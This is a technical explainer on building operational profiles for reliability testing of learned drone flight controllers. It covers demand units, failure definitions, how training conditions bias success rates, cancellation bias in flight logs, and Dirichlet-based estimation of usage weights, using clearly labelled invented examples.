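# Operational profiles for testing learned drone controllers

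## What an operational profile is and why it matters for learned drone controllers

An operational profile is a probability distribution over the conditions in which people will use a system. The idea comes from software engineering. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories and two co-authors introduced it in a 1987 book. According to Musa's *The Operational Profile* (1996), they wanted tests to resemble real use so that measured reliability would reflect real use. Musa described the practice in a conference overview, *The operational profile in software reliability engineering* (1992), and in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993), where he called the profile a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used".

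*Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines an operational profile as the list of inputs with their relative frequencies. Nobody can predict the next input, but some turn up more often than others. One of Musa's worked examples is Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service adapted from an AT&T project. In his 1999 slides, answered voice calls to subscribers without a pager make up 0.18 of use, unanswered ones 0.17 and fax calls 0.15, and the remaining operations bring the total to 1.

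Software has a failure rate only relative to an operational profile. The table uses invented numbers to show why, for two operators who fly the same drone with the same control software, one over sheltered farmland and the other along a windy coast.

| Condition | Failure probability per flight | Share of inland operator's flights | Share of coastal operator's flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm air | 0.0001 | 98% | 60% |
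| Strong gusts | 0.01 | 2% | 40% |
| All flights | depends on the operator | 0.0003 failures per flight | 0.0041 failures per flight |

Each figure in the bottom row is the sum of each condition's share of flights multiplied by its failure probability. The coastal operator has about fourteen times as many failures per flight as the inland operator, even though both use the same software. Gusts also account for two thirds of the inland operator's failures, although only one in fifty of its flights encounters them.

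The table counts flights, but it could have counted another kind of demand, the reliability engineer's term for one unit of use that can succeed or fail. For road vehicles, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) allows a demand to be a trip, a mission or a scenario, as long as the statistical assumptions, such as independence between demands, hold at that level. For a drone, a demand might be a flight, a landing or an encounter with another aircraft.

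A failure happens on a demand. Musa and Ackerman say that a run fails when its outputs do not meet the requirements, and they reserve the word "fault" for the program defect that caused the failure. Musa's later definition, in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, is broader and covers any departure of the system's behaviour from what users need. The broader definition suits learned software better, because nobody writes down the correct motor command for every possible sensor reading.

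### From sensor reading to motor command

A learned controller is flight software trained on recorded data or simulated trials to map sensor readings to commands. In a conventional controller, engineers write that mapping as equations and tune it.

In the usual control loop for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), motion sensors and often a camera or satellite receiver produce readings. A program called a state estimator uses them to estimate the drone's position, orientation, velocity and rate of turn. The neural network takes that estimate as input and computes four numbers, one per motor. The motors change speed, the drone moves, and the sensors take new readings. The network in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) has 17 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 nodes and four outputs, and it repeats this loop 100 times a second.

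These networks can be very small. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) flew ten different real quadrotors, from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, with one network of 2,084 parameters. They first trained 1,000 "teacher" networks by reinforcement learning (trial and error in a simulator, guided by a numerical reward), each on its own simulated quadrotor. Then they trained a single network to imitate all the teachers. The final network keeps a short memory between steps and uses it to estimate how the particular drone responds.

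The learned part of a controller can cover only some of the steps from sensors to motors. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the network outputs only a total thrust and desired rates of turn, which conventional onboard feedback controllers turn into motor commands. At the other extreme, the network in *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) works from camera images and motion sensing, without an explicit state estimate.

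This choice affects which conditions belong in the profile. Glare can directly affect a vision-based network, while a network that takes its input from a state estimator is affected by the estimator's errors. Eschmann and colleagues saw slow vertical oscillations on some of their real drones and reproduced them in simulation by delaying the velocity signal by 10 to 30 milliseconds. Signal delay is therefore worth recording for that controller, even though it is unrelated to weather.

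Control also differs from telephony in that a controller's next sensor reading depends on its last command, whereas a phone call arrives regardless of what the software did with the previous one. A profile over raw sensor readings would therefore change every time someone retrained the network. It makes more sense to define the profile over external conditions, meaning those the controller does not choose, such as wind, payload and the state in which it takes over. *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (2022) takes roughly this approach for robots in general. It checks whether an unsafe state is reachable from a given initial state, then uses the operational profile to combine these local results into a claim about reliability.

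### What counts as a failure in each job

A drone controller's most basic job is attitude control, which means reaching and holding a commanded orientation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) scored a learned controller for fixed-wing drones on success rate, rise time, settling time and overshoot. Losing control of the aircraft is a failure under any definition, but whether slow settling counts as a failure depends on the user. It may matter to a camera operator but not to a parcel carrier.

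A navigation controller has to reach its destination without hitting anything. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to fly through racing gates among obstacles it had not seen before. The natural failures to count in that task are collisions and missed gates. For a delivery flight, failures would also include arriving at the wrong place and leaving permitted airspace.

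Landing fails when the drone touches down too hard, tips over or misses the pad. Collision avoidance fails when the drone comes closer to another aircraft than an agreed minimum distance. Here each encounter with another aircraft counts as a demand, since most flights may contain none. A needless evasive manoeuvre might also count as a lesser failure. Musa and Ackerman group failures into severity classes, each with its own failure rate.

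These definitions of failure need not match the one used in training. Eschmann and colleagues end a simulated trial, with a heavy penalty, when the drone is more than 20 arm lengths from its target, moves faster than 2 metres per second or spins faster than 35 radians per second. These limits are sensible for training but poorly define failure in service. In one real test, they switched the network on in mid-air at 4.5 metres per second, well above the speed limit, and it brought the drone to a hover. The limits can also miss failures. For a drone with 12.5-centimetre arms, 20 arm lengths is 2.5 metres, so it could hover steadily two metres to one side of its landing pad without ending the simulated trial, even though it would miss the pad in a real landing.

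### Permitted conditions and their frequencies

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The term is common in road-vehicle testing, and Zhao and colleagues describe the domain as an operational profile without the distribution. A drone's domain might be "wind up to 10 metres per second, payload up to 1.5 kilograms, daylight". The two operators in the table could both fly entirely within that domain, and one could still have a failure rate fourteen times the other's.

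Much of the published testing helps define the domain but not the profile. Eschmann and colleagues flew outdoors in wind of about 7 metres per second, gusting to 10, and saw no sign of instability. They also loaded the drone with up to 1.2 kilograms of water bottles. These tests are decent evidence that such conditions could be permitted, but no number of test flights can show how many flights in a year would encounter them.

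The payload tests also show a weakness of lists of limits. The drone could hover with 1.2 kilograms, but the trajectory-following demonstration used 600 grams. A domain that limits payload and manoeuvre separately permits the heaviest load together with the sharpest turn. Whoever draws up a profile has to assign that combination a probability, and so at least has to think about it.

### Two purposes of testing

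Testers run some tests to find faults and others to estimate how often the system will fail. Musa and Ackerman separated these two purposes in 1989. Zhao and colleagues call them debug testing and acceptance testing, and say the key difference is whether testers draw the test cases from the operational profile.

Testers looking for faults can use any source of test cases. A crash in a freak gust exposes a weakness that engineers can fix, however unlikely the gust was. But an estimate of the failure rate depends on the mix of tests, because it is the fraction of test flights that fail. Suppose a tester flies the drone described in the table in calm air for half the flights and in strong gusts for the other half. The tester should expect about 50 failures per 10,000 flights, while the coastal operator should expect 41 and the inland operator 3.

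The tester has two options. One is to draw test flights from the profile. In the StickyMinds version of the Fone Follower example, fax calls received 17 percent of the 500 test cases, or 85. Musa and Ackerman argue that if testers choose cases strictly this way and the software stays the same, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate later observed in the field.

The other way is to test in whatever proportions are convenient and correct the results afterwards. Musa and Ackerman describe a crude correction for tests that cut out repetition and therefore provoke failures faster than ordinary use would. Their example project had a "test-compression factor" of two, so they halved the measured failure rate to predict the rate in service. A single factor would not work for the drone, because the half-and-half test overstates the inland operator's failure rate by a factor of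 about 17 and the coastal operator's by about 1.2. The result for each condition has to be weighted by each operator's own profile. Musa also let testers run critical operations more often than their share of use, which helps find serious faults but biases the raw failure count, so those results need some correction too.

Testers can look for faults without an operational profile, but they may spend their effort on faults that users would almost never encounter. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by E. Adams of large IBM systems, in which over 60 percent of the faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could remove hundreds of these faults without helping users. Tests drawn from the profile tend to find the faults that users would encounter, and Zhao and colleagues note that there is no formal proof that deliberately difficult tests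 are better than these, even for debugging.

### Why a success rate in training is not a failure rate in service

Engineers choose training conditions to teach the network. In *RAPTOR*, only one simulated trial in ten starts with the drone at rest on the target. The others start with it already moving and turning, tilted by up to 90 degrees and up to ten arm lengths from the target, whereas a parcel drone spends nearly all its time close to level. Training includes these hard starts because easy ones soon stop teaching the network much. The teacher networks learned the main flying skills in the first 100,000 steps and spent most of the rest of the million-step run learning to recover from difficult positions. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts every trial with the drone lying on the ground in an arbitrary attitude, as it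 would after a crash in service.

The same is true of simulated wind. Eschmann and colleagues represent disturbances as a random force whose typical size depends on the parameters of each simulated drone. In reality, a 40-gram drone and a 2-kilogram drone flying over the same field meet the same wind. The scaling helps training, but it does not describe the wind in any place where someone might fly.

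Training on violent starts makes a controller look worse than it would in ordinary use, while leaving out a condition that occurs in service can make it look better. The 2019 fixed-wing controller was trained without wind or turbulence. It later coped with many wind conditions in simulation, but the paper still calls for checks against uncertain aerodynamics before any real flight.

Running more simulations does not solve this problem. *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management* (2024) trained agents to respond to hazards during air-taxi and similar operations, using over 798 million simulated operations, or 266 million flight hours. Those hours are much weaker evidence about failure in service than they sound, because the agents were changing throughout, so most of the hours belong to versions that nobody would deploy, and because the operations came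 from a training curriculum. The paper lists safety-critical assurance as an open challenge.

Evaluation after training holds the controller fixed, but it is often brief. *A Heuristic Approach* reports 100 trials of 10 seconds each, under 17 minutes of flight in total. Other common figures do not count failures. *RAPTOR*, for example, reports an average tracking error of 11 centimetres on a slow figure-eight, which measures how closely the drone follows its path while it is flying.

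Machine-learning researchers have met the same problem with classifiers, networks that sort inputs such as images into categories. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* that accuracy on a test set estimates reliability only if the set represents the operational profile. They add that developers normally balance training data so that the network does well on every category. Their work does not deal with flight, but the same reasoning applies, because a balanced set of wind conditions is equivalent to the half-and-half test.

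A benchmark can even rank two controllers in the wrong order for a particular user. Suppose a second controller fails on 5 flights in 10,000 in any wind. On the half-and-half test it fails a tenth as often as the first, and the coastal operator should switch to it. But switching would raise the inland operator's failures from 3 to 5 per 10,000 flights.

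## Choosing the unit of use and the conditions to record

Testers have to list a drone's uses before they can assign probabilities to them. In his 1993 article, Musa builds such a list in five levels: customers, users, system modes, functions and operations. Each level divides the previous one into smaller groups and gives each group a share of use. Musa worked on telephone systems, so the following application of his method to a delivery drone is invented, as are its numbers.

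A customer is whoever acquires the system. Suppose a manufacturer sells one model of drone to a parcel company, which makes about 90% of the flights, and to a hospital group, which makes the rest. The parcel company's drones lower parcels into gardens by winch, while the hospitals' drones land on rooftop pads.

Users are the people who put the drone to work, and one customer can have several kinds of user. In both organisations, dispatchers send drones out on deliveries and technicians fly short checks after repairs. Of every 1,000 flights, 960 are deliveries and 40 are checks.

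A system mode is a group of operations during which the system behaves differently from how it behaves in other modes. This drone has a delivery mode, a maintenance mode and an emergency mode. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) divides operations more finely into planning, system checks, launch, mission, return to land, post-flight work and emergencies. The survey is about security, but its list is useful for checking that a set of modes is complete. A flight controller works only during launch, mission, return and emergencies, so its profile can leave out the other phases.

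A function is a task as the user sees it, such as "deliver the parcel". An operation is a task as the finished system carries it out. In the StickyMinds article, Musa defines an operation as a major logical task that returns control to the system when complete. "Deliver the parcel" becomes two operations, hovering over a garden with a load on a cable and landing on a roof, because they are different control problems.

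In the table, 850 deliveries end with the drone lowering the package by winch, 10 end in an emergency landing on the way out, and 100 end with a landing on a hospital pad, from which the drone takes off again. The counts exclude crashes.

| Operation | Times per 1,000 flights | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Take off with a parcel | 960 | 0.192 |
| Take off empty | 140 | 0.028 |
| Fly out with a parcel | 960 | 0.192 |
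| Hover and lower a parcel by winch | 850 | 0.170 |
| Land on a hospital pad with a parcel | 100 | 0.020 |
| Fly back empty | 950 | 0.190 |
| Land at base | 990 | 0.198 |
| Fly a maintenance check | 40 | 0.008 |
| Make an emergency landing with a parcel | 10 | 0.002 |
| All operations | 5,000 | 1.000 |

The emergency row should include only emergencies that start outside the controller, such as a battery fault. If bad control forces the drone down, that is a failure of the operation it was performing. Counting it as a kind of use would also give every controller a different profile.

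A manufacturer with fifty customers could hardly test against fifty such tables. Juhlin (1992), in *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, dealt with this at AT&T by splitting the profile into a configuration profile and a usage profile. The aim was to reduce the variety of customers to a set of test environments that a commercial test team could run but that still resembled real customers. For the drone, the configuration profile might give the share of aircraft with winches, and the usage profile what each type of aircraft does.

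A table of operations is most of the profile for telephone software, but it is probably the easy part for a drone, because the conditions within each operation also need their own probabilities. In the StickyMinds article's procedure, testers assign test cases to operations and then choose among the kinds of input within each operation with equal probability. If they did this for "land at base", they would test gales as often as calm air, which would bring back the bias of the half-and-half test.

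### Control steps, phases and whole flights

Those probabilities depend on what counts as one demand. Musa recommends counting failures per "natural unit", such as a phone call or a transaction, because customers care about such units directly. A drone has several possible natural units, and they differ greatly in size.

The smallest unit of use is the control step, one pass from sensor reading to motor command. At 100 steps a second, a 20-minute flight contains 120,000 of them. Consecutive steps are only a hundredth of a second apart, so the drone is in almost the same state and usually in the same gust, and the steps should not be counted as independent trials.

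Correlation between steps can greatly increase the standard error. Suppose a tester wants to estimate the fraction of time the drone is more than a metre off its path, and the correlation between two moments falls off exponentially with a time constant of five seconds. Neighbouring steps then have a correlation ρ of about 0.998. This makes the variance of an average over many steps larger than it would be for independent steps by a factor of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), or about 1,000, so the 120,000 steps are equivalent to roughly 120 independent readings. If the drone was off its path 1 percent of the time, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.03 if the steps are treated as independent.

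For conditions that stay fixed during a flight, the number of steps overstates the amount of evidence even more. One flight with a 600-gram parcel is one observation of how the drone flies with that parcel, however many steps it contains.

Crashes raise a different problem because each flight can have at most one. A crash probability of one in a million per step amounts to about an 11 percent chance of a crash in a flight of 120,000 steps. Ten flights without a crash contain 1.2 million steps but provide only ten flights' worth of evidence about crashing.

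A demand can also be a starting state. The tester places the simulated drone at some position, speed and tilt, lets the controller fly for a fixed time and records whether the drone stays safe. The 2022 reachability method for robots uses starting states this way. The trials can be independent because the tester draws a new starting state for each one. Starting states suit a controller that takes over from another in mid-air, if the tester knows how often each kind of handover occurs. They are less suitable for testing a whole delivery, because much of the difficulty may arise ten minutes after take-off.

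Dividing a flight into phases shows where failures happen. The phases also have usable boundaries. Shrestha and colleagues, for example, define the launch phase as the period from take-off until the drone reaches cruising altitude. But the phases of a flight depend on one another. A drone that flies home into a headwind begins its landing with a low battery. The probability of a successful flight is therefore the probability that launch succeeds, times the probability that the mission succeeds given a successful launch, and so on through the later phases. Multiplying success rates from separate tests of each phase is valid only if each test starts from the conditions that the earlier phases leave behind.

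Some work on drone reliability weights flight phases by time. In *Reliability Assessment of Actuator Architectures for Unmanned Aircraft*, Venkataraman, Seiler and colleagues studied an 8-kilogram fixed-wing drone that photographs farmland by flying back and forth in parallel lines. With waypoints 1,000 metres apart along the lines and 200 metres apart between them, they put the probability of straight and level flight at 0.74 and that of a banked turn at 0.26. Time is the right weight for their problem, a jammed control surface, because a jam can happen at any moment. It would be a poor weight for hard landings, because touchdown takes up a tiny share of flying time but happens at least once in every flight that reaches the ground.

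Collision-avoidance tests count encounters instead. To convert a failure probability per encounter into a probability per flight, testers need the number of encounters per flight, which may vary a great deal between a rural route and a route near an airfield.

A flight is the most sensible demand for the delivery drone as a whole, because it is what the customer pays for and it includes every phase in order. Flights on the same day may not meet Zhao and colleagues' condition that demands be independent, because fifty flights on one windy afternoon sample only one afternoon's weather. Testers can spread flights over many days, and they should treat flights from the same day as a group when they calculate uncertainty.

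### States that depend on the controller

Suppose a company builds a profile from the positions, speeds and tilts logged over a year of flights under its current controller, which rarely tilts the drone beyond 10 degrees. It then installs a new controller that banks at 35 degrees in every turn. Tests drawn from the log would almost never start from a steep bank, although the new controller spends part of every flight in one.

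Let *x* be the drone's state, *u* the command, *w* the external conditions and *t* the control step. The next state is *x*(t+1) = *f*(*x*(t), *u*(t), *w*(t)), where *f* describes the drone's physics, and the controller π sets *u*(t) = π(*x*(t)). Every state after the first therefore depends on π, so changing π changes the distribution of states even when wind and payload stay the same.

Venkataraman and colleagues describe this dependence for a drone's control surfaces, whose distribution of deflections varies with the mission, the gusts and the control law. A rudder's deflections, for instance, have one distribution when engineers tune the control law for coordinated turns and another when they tune it to damp yaw. Their aircraft had a classical controller, but there is no reason to expect a smaller effect with a learned one.

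Their figures also show how much the choice of controller can matter. In straight and level flight, the elevator's deflection averaged −4.22 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1.08. In one version of the aircraft, the drone could still fly home with the elevator stuck anywhere from −25 to −4.1 degrees. If the deflections were normally distributed, about 46 percent of jams would leave the elevator outside that range. A controller that flew a little slower, and so held the elevator one degree further up, would reduce that to about 15 percent. Even with the same hardware, mission and weather, a reliability figure based on the first controller's deflections would be badly wrong for the second.

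A profile over external conditions avoids this problem. The tester draws the starting state *x*(0) and the conditions *w* over the whole flight from the profile, and the simulator produces the remaining states for whichever controller is under test, so the same profile works for every version of the software. However, the result depends on the accuracy of *f*, whereas a log of real flights at least reflects real physics.

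An operational profile for a learned drone controller covers the whole drone, not just its neural network. The survey *Software testing with an operational profile* (2014) includes the software's boundary, which sets the profile's scope, among the features that distinguish kinds of profile.

### Which conditions to record, and how

Some operating conditions depend partly on the controller. A controller that flies higher meets stronger wind, and one that makes constant small corrections drains the battery faster. An operator may also adjust the stick more often if the drone wobbles. It helps to record the underlying causes before the controller can affect them: the wind at each place and height, the battery's condition at take-off, and the destination the operator asked for. The table applies this to a delivery drone.

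| Condition | What to record | How to measure it | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and gusts | Speed and direction at flying height | Wind sensors on masts, or estimates from the drone's own motion | Time series, several readings a second for gusts |
| Payload | Mass and point of attachment | Scales at loading | Single value, plus the time of release |
| Battery | Charge, temperature and remaining capacity at take-off | Battery electronics and periodic capacity tests | Single values |
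| Satellite signal | Satellites in view, signal strength, outages | Receiver log | Time series |
| Light | Brightness and the sun's position | Light sensor, and calculation from time and place | Time series for a camera-based controller |
| Obstacles | Position and height of trees, cables and buildings | Survey or laser scan of the route | Map, plus a time series for moving objects |
| Other aircraft | Position and velocity | Radar and radio position broadcasts | Time series |
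| Link quality | Delay and lost messages | Radio log | Time series |
| Operator input | Destination, changes of plan, manual commands | Ground-station log | Time series |

Each measurement method has limits. A mast measures wind at one point and may miss the turbulence behind a building. Wind estimates from the drone's motion cover its actual route, but they rely on a model of how the drone responds to wind, so errors in that model carry over into the profile. Radio broadcasts reveal only the aircraft that transmit them.

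A condition should be recorded as a time series when the timing of its changes can affect the outcome. A steady wind of 8 metres per second and one that swings between 3 and 13 every few seconds have the same average, but the second is much harder to fly in. Losing the satellite signal may also be harmless in still air but dangerous during a gust beside a wall, and only logs that share a clock can show how often signal loss and such gusts happen together.

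*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a record. It describes a neural network, trained on data from Airbus's in-service fleet, that estimates a helicopter's weight during take-off but does not control the aircraft. Each input consists of 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power, recorded twice a second for 25 time steps, or about 12 seconds. Two readings a second may be enough to estimate a helicopter's weight, but they would miss most of a gust's effect on a small drone whose controller runs 100 times a second.

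The demand in this case is a take-off. The network's memory carries information from one time step to the next, but the software resets it before each estimate. This helps keep demands separate, because nothing carries over from the previous take-off.

Valot and colleagues define the operational design domain by giving each parameter a lower and an upper bound. These bounds are simple to check in flight, but they allow combinations of values that no helicopter would produce. Their definition allows a narrower domain where the data are too sparse or the model performs badly. A separate function marks the estimate as invalid whenever the inputs fall outside the domain.

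The test set had to be large enough to give a 99 percent probability that the average error over the whole domain lies within 5 percent of the average error on the test set. One calculation method required more than 1,811 samples, and the test set had 2,110. The measured error averaged 1.9 percent of the maximum take-off weight, against a limit of 3 percent.

The sample size is adequate for estimating an average, but the confidence interval applies only to the distribution that supplied the samples, which here means the take-offs in the fleet data. The paper instead defines the population as any possible data in the domain, with no probabilities attached. An operator who mostly lifts heavy loads at high altitude could see a different average error without leaving the domain. The result also gives little assurance about any particular region of the domain, because 2,110 samples are very few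 for exploring combinations of 350 numbers.

### Dividing the conditions into cells

To count failures by condition, a tester has to sort flights into cells, which are non-overlapping groups that together include every possible flight. The tester first has to summarize any time series, for example as average wind, strongest gust or total minutes without a satellite signal. An "everything else" cell should hold any flights that don't fit the other cells.

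Demands within a cell should be about equally hard. Take a cell for winds between 5 and 15 metres per second, and suppose the drone fails on 1 flight in 10,000 in the lower half of that range and 1 in 100 in the upper half. If nine tenths of the test flights are in the lower half, the cell's measured failure probability is about 0.0011. If service flights divide evenly between the halves, the true figure is about 0.0051, nearly five times as high. This error arises even if the tester gives the cell exactly the right usage weight. Splitting the cell at 10 metres per second solves the problem, as does choosing test winds within the cell in the same proportions as in real use.

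Input values are easier to group for conventional software than for a neural network. Tian's *Software Quality Engineering* (2005) describes a simple form of partition testing in which one value represents its whole group. That is reasonable if every value in the group takes the same path through the program. Musa similarly divides the values within an operation into groups that cause different processing. A typical neural network performs much the same arithmetic on every input, so its code doesn't show where to divide the groups. Testers have to set the boundaries using physics and earlier tests, and they cannot treat a single flight as representative of a whole cell.

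Testers must also be able to assign a flight to a cell before they know its outcome. "Flights in which the drone met a gust too strong for it" breaks this rule because it contains only failures by definition. "Flights with tilts above 40 degrees" is a less obvious mistake, because steep tilt may be an early sign of losing control. If so, failures would fall into this cell whatever the weather was.

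Crashes can also distort how flights are sorted by wind. If a drone crashes three minutes into a 20-minute flight, its log covers only those three minutes, and the strongest gust recorded may well be milder than the strongest over the full flight. Sorting by that figure moves crashes into the calmer cells. If the crash destroys the log, the flight ends up under "wind unknown" along with other crashes. Measuring wind from the ground over the planned duration of the flight avoids both errors.

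Past failures are a good reason to split a cell, but the tester should use new flights to estimate the new cell's failure probability. For example, a tester who draws a tight boundary around three crashes should not estimate that cell's failure probability from the same flights.

All these rules favour small cells, and the number of cells grows quickly. With average wind and gusts counted separately, the table of conditions has ten entries. Dividing each into five bands gives 5 to the power of 10, or 9,765,625 cells, before any further division by operation. A fleet making 1,000 flights a day would need almost 27 years to make that many flights, and even then some cells for common conditions would hold thousands of flights while most cells stayed empty.

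Some cells are impossible, such as bright sun at midnight. Testers can also drop conditions that cannot affect a given controller, such as light if its control loop uses no camera. Cutting the list to four conditions with five bands each leaves 625 cells, which is manageable, but testers need a reason for each condition they drop. They can also merge neighbouring cells if tests show similar failure rates in both. If many conditions still matter, the remaining option is to abandon the grid and estimate a smooth probability density over all of them.

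## Estimating how often each condition occurs

After dividing the conditions into cells, a tester estimates each cell's usage weight, p_i, which is the probability that a demand falls in that cell. To estimate the weights for next year's deliveries, a company can use its flight logs, weather records, mission plans, the flights of similar drones and the judgement of experienced staff. None of these sources describes next year's deliveries exactly, and each is inaccurate in a different way.

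### Where the numbers come from

Flight logs record the conditions drones actually met. Of these sources, only the logs show which conditions occurred together, such as a heavy parcel, a cold battery and a headwind on the same trip. But they cover only the flights the company chose to make, with the drones and routes it had at the time.

Logs also have gaps. Suppose the logs of 1,000 flights show strong gusts in 60 and have no gust reading for 100. The true share of gusty flights could be anything from 6 to 16 percent. Dividing 60 by the 900 flights with readings gives 6.7 percent, but that is right only if readings go missing as often in calm air as in gusts. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) similarly argues that missing detail in failure records leaves an assessor unsure about the past, and that any claim about future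 reliability should include that uncertainty.

Weather records cover every hour, including the hours when nobody flew. However, a weather station typically measures wind 10 metres above open ground, and a drone may fly at 60 metres or between buildings. A common rule of thumb for open ground is that wind speed rises with the one-seventh power of height, so a wind of 8 metres per second at the station would be about 10.3 at 60 metres. Weather records also give every hour equal weight, so if most customers order in the afternoon, the tester should count afternoon weather more heavily than night weather.

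Mission plans give routes, payloads and delivery times. For a service that has not started, they may be the only evidence about what the drones will carry and where. Venkataraman and colleagues took their weights for straight flight and turns from such a plan. Plans leave out diversions, late departures and waiting above a busy pad, so a profile built from them will probably be more orderly than actual operations.

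A company can fill gaps in its own records with data from flights by similar drones. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) suggests building an "operational dataset" from the history of similar products, rescaling it with expert knowledge and adding simulated data. According to the paper, nobody has to label this data by hand, because a profile needs only the inputs, not the correct outputs. However, a similar drone may have flown under different weather limits or at a different height. Its wind readings are easier to reuse than its tilt angles, which depend on its controller.

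When there are no records of how often a condition occurs, experts can estimate it. A pilot who knows a valley might say that 10 to 30 flights in 100 will meet strong gusts there. However, people remember frightening flights better than uneventful ones, and they tend to give ranges that are too narrow. It helps to ask for a low and a high figure and to record the experience they are based on.

### Cancelled flights

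Cancellations cause the most serious bias in flight logs. Operators ground drones in bad weather, so a log covers only the weather in which someone decided to fly. With a more capable controller, operators will fly on days when they would previously have cancelled.

In the invented example below, the old rules allow half the deliveries in moderate wind and none in strong wind. The new rules allow all deliveries in moderate wind and 60 percent of those in strong wind.

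| Wind at flying height | Deliveries requested | Flights under old rules | Flights under new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 m/s | 700 | 700 (87.5%) | 700 (72.9%) |
| 8 to 12 m/s | 200 | 100 (12.5%) | 200 (20.8%) |
| Above 12 m/s | 100 | 0 (0%) | 60 (6.3%) |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |

If the new controller fails on 1 flight in 10,000 in light wind, 1 in 1,000 in moderate wind and 1 in 100 in strong wind, the failure probability estimated from the old log is about 0.0002 per flight. The true probability under the new rules is about 0.0009, more than four times as high, even though the weather and the customers are the same.

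Let r_i be the share of requests that fall in cell i, and a_i the probability that the operator accepts such a request. The usage weight is then

p_i = r_i a_i / Σ_k r_k a_k.

The p_i estimated from a flight log reflect the old acceptance rule. To get the weights for a new rule, the tester has to estimate the r_i and substitute the new a_i. Estimating r_i is easy in the moderate band, where the operator accepted half the requests, so the tester can count each logged flight twice. The log has no flights in the strong band to scale up, so there the tester needs a record of cancelled requests matched with the weather at the time, which many companies may not keep.

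Two further problems are harder to correct. First, the log usually includes a few flights in strong wind because the forecast was wrong, and these overrepresent sudden squalls, which forecasters miss more often than steady gales. Second, customers who know that the service stops in a gale don't place orders in one, so even the list of cancelled requests understates how many would order if the drones kept flying.

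### Counting flights in each cell

With a suitable set of records, the simplest estimate of a cell's usage weight is *m*/*M*, where *m* is the number of flights in the cell and *M* is the total number of flights. If 300 of 2,000 flights were in winds of 8 to 12 metres per second, the estimated weight is 0.15. If the flights were independent, its standard error would be √(0.15 × 0.85 / 2,000), or 0.8 percentage points.

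But flights on the same day share that day's weather. If the log covers 20 flights a day for 100 days, and the wind stays in one band all day, it holds only 100 independent readings. The standard error is then 3.6 percentage points, and a 95 percent interval runs from about 8 to 22 percent. Real winds change during the day, so the true standard error will be somewhere between this one and the one for independent flights.

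When a new route has only 20 flights, 3 of them in moderate wind, it is unclear how much to trust the fraction 3/20. A Bayesian estimate combines the count with a prior, a distribution that represents belief before seeing the data. The usual prior for a set of proportions is the Dirichlet distribution, which has the same effect as adding *s* imaginary flights to the log, with a share t_i of them in cell i. If *m* of the *M* logged flights are in cell i, the estimate becomes (*m* + *s*t_i)/(*M* + *s*).

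It is hard to choose t_i. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) points out that even splitting the imaginary flights equally between cells makes the result depend on how someone has grouped the events. For example, the standard uniform prior amounts to one imaginary flight per cell. If there are five cells, the estimate for the new route is (3 + 1)/(20 + 5), or 16 percent. If the tester divides the other conditions more finely, so that there are 625 cells in all, the estimate drops to 4/645, or 0.6 percent, even though this cell and its flights haven't changed.

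### Giving each weight a range

The imprecise Dirichlet model, which the statistician Peter Walley proposed in 1996, avoids the choice. It fixes *s* and lets t_i take every value between 0 and 1. At one extreme none of the imaginary flights are in the cell, and at the other all of them are, so the estimate runs

from *m*/(*s* + *M*) to (*m* + *s*)/(*s* + *M*).

Walley suggested setting *s* between 1 and 2. In *More Agents, More Reliable*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose these bounds for the operational profile of a system built from several language models, arguing that a single prior is hard to defend when the usage log is short. With *s* = 2, the new route's weight lies between 3/22 and 5/22, or 13.6 to 22.7 percent, whether there are five cells or 625.

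For the common cell with 300 flights in 2,000, the range is 300/2,002 to 302/2,002, or 14.99 to 15.08 percent. This range shows only how much the average estimate depends on the prior. It is not a confidence interval, because it leaves out the chance variation in which flights were logged. To include both, the tester can take a 95 percent interval under each extreme prior and use the outermost limits, which gives about 13.5 to 16.7 percent. This wider interval assumes independent flights, so it is still too narrow if whole days share the same wind.

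The weights must also add up to one, so they cannot all be at their upper limits at once. With 625 cells, 2,000 flights and *s* = 2, the upper limits sum to 1.62, because each is calculated by putting both imaginary flights in that cell.

If an expert has given a range, the tester can use it to narrow t_i. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) does this for faults that disable several components at once, using expert bounds on the average share of each kind of event. It also finds that *s* = 2 is a poor choice when a count is zero, because the estimate falls towards zero too fast.

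Suppose the pilot's 10 to 30 percent applies to the moderate-wind cell on the new route, and the tester sets *s* = 10, so that the opinion counts as much as ten flights. If 3 of 20 logged flights were in moderate wind, the range is (3 + 1)/30 to (3 + 3)/30, or 13 to 20 percent. If 12 of the 20 were in moderate wind, which hardly fits the pilot's opinion, the range with *s* still fixed at 10 is 43 to 50 percent. This range is exactly as wide as the first, so it doesn't show that the pilot's opinion conflicts with the log.

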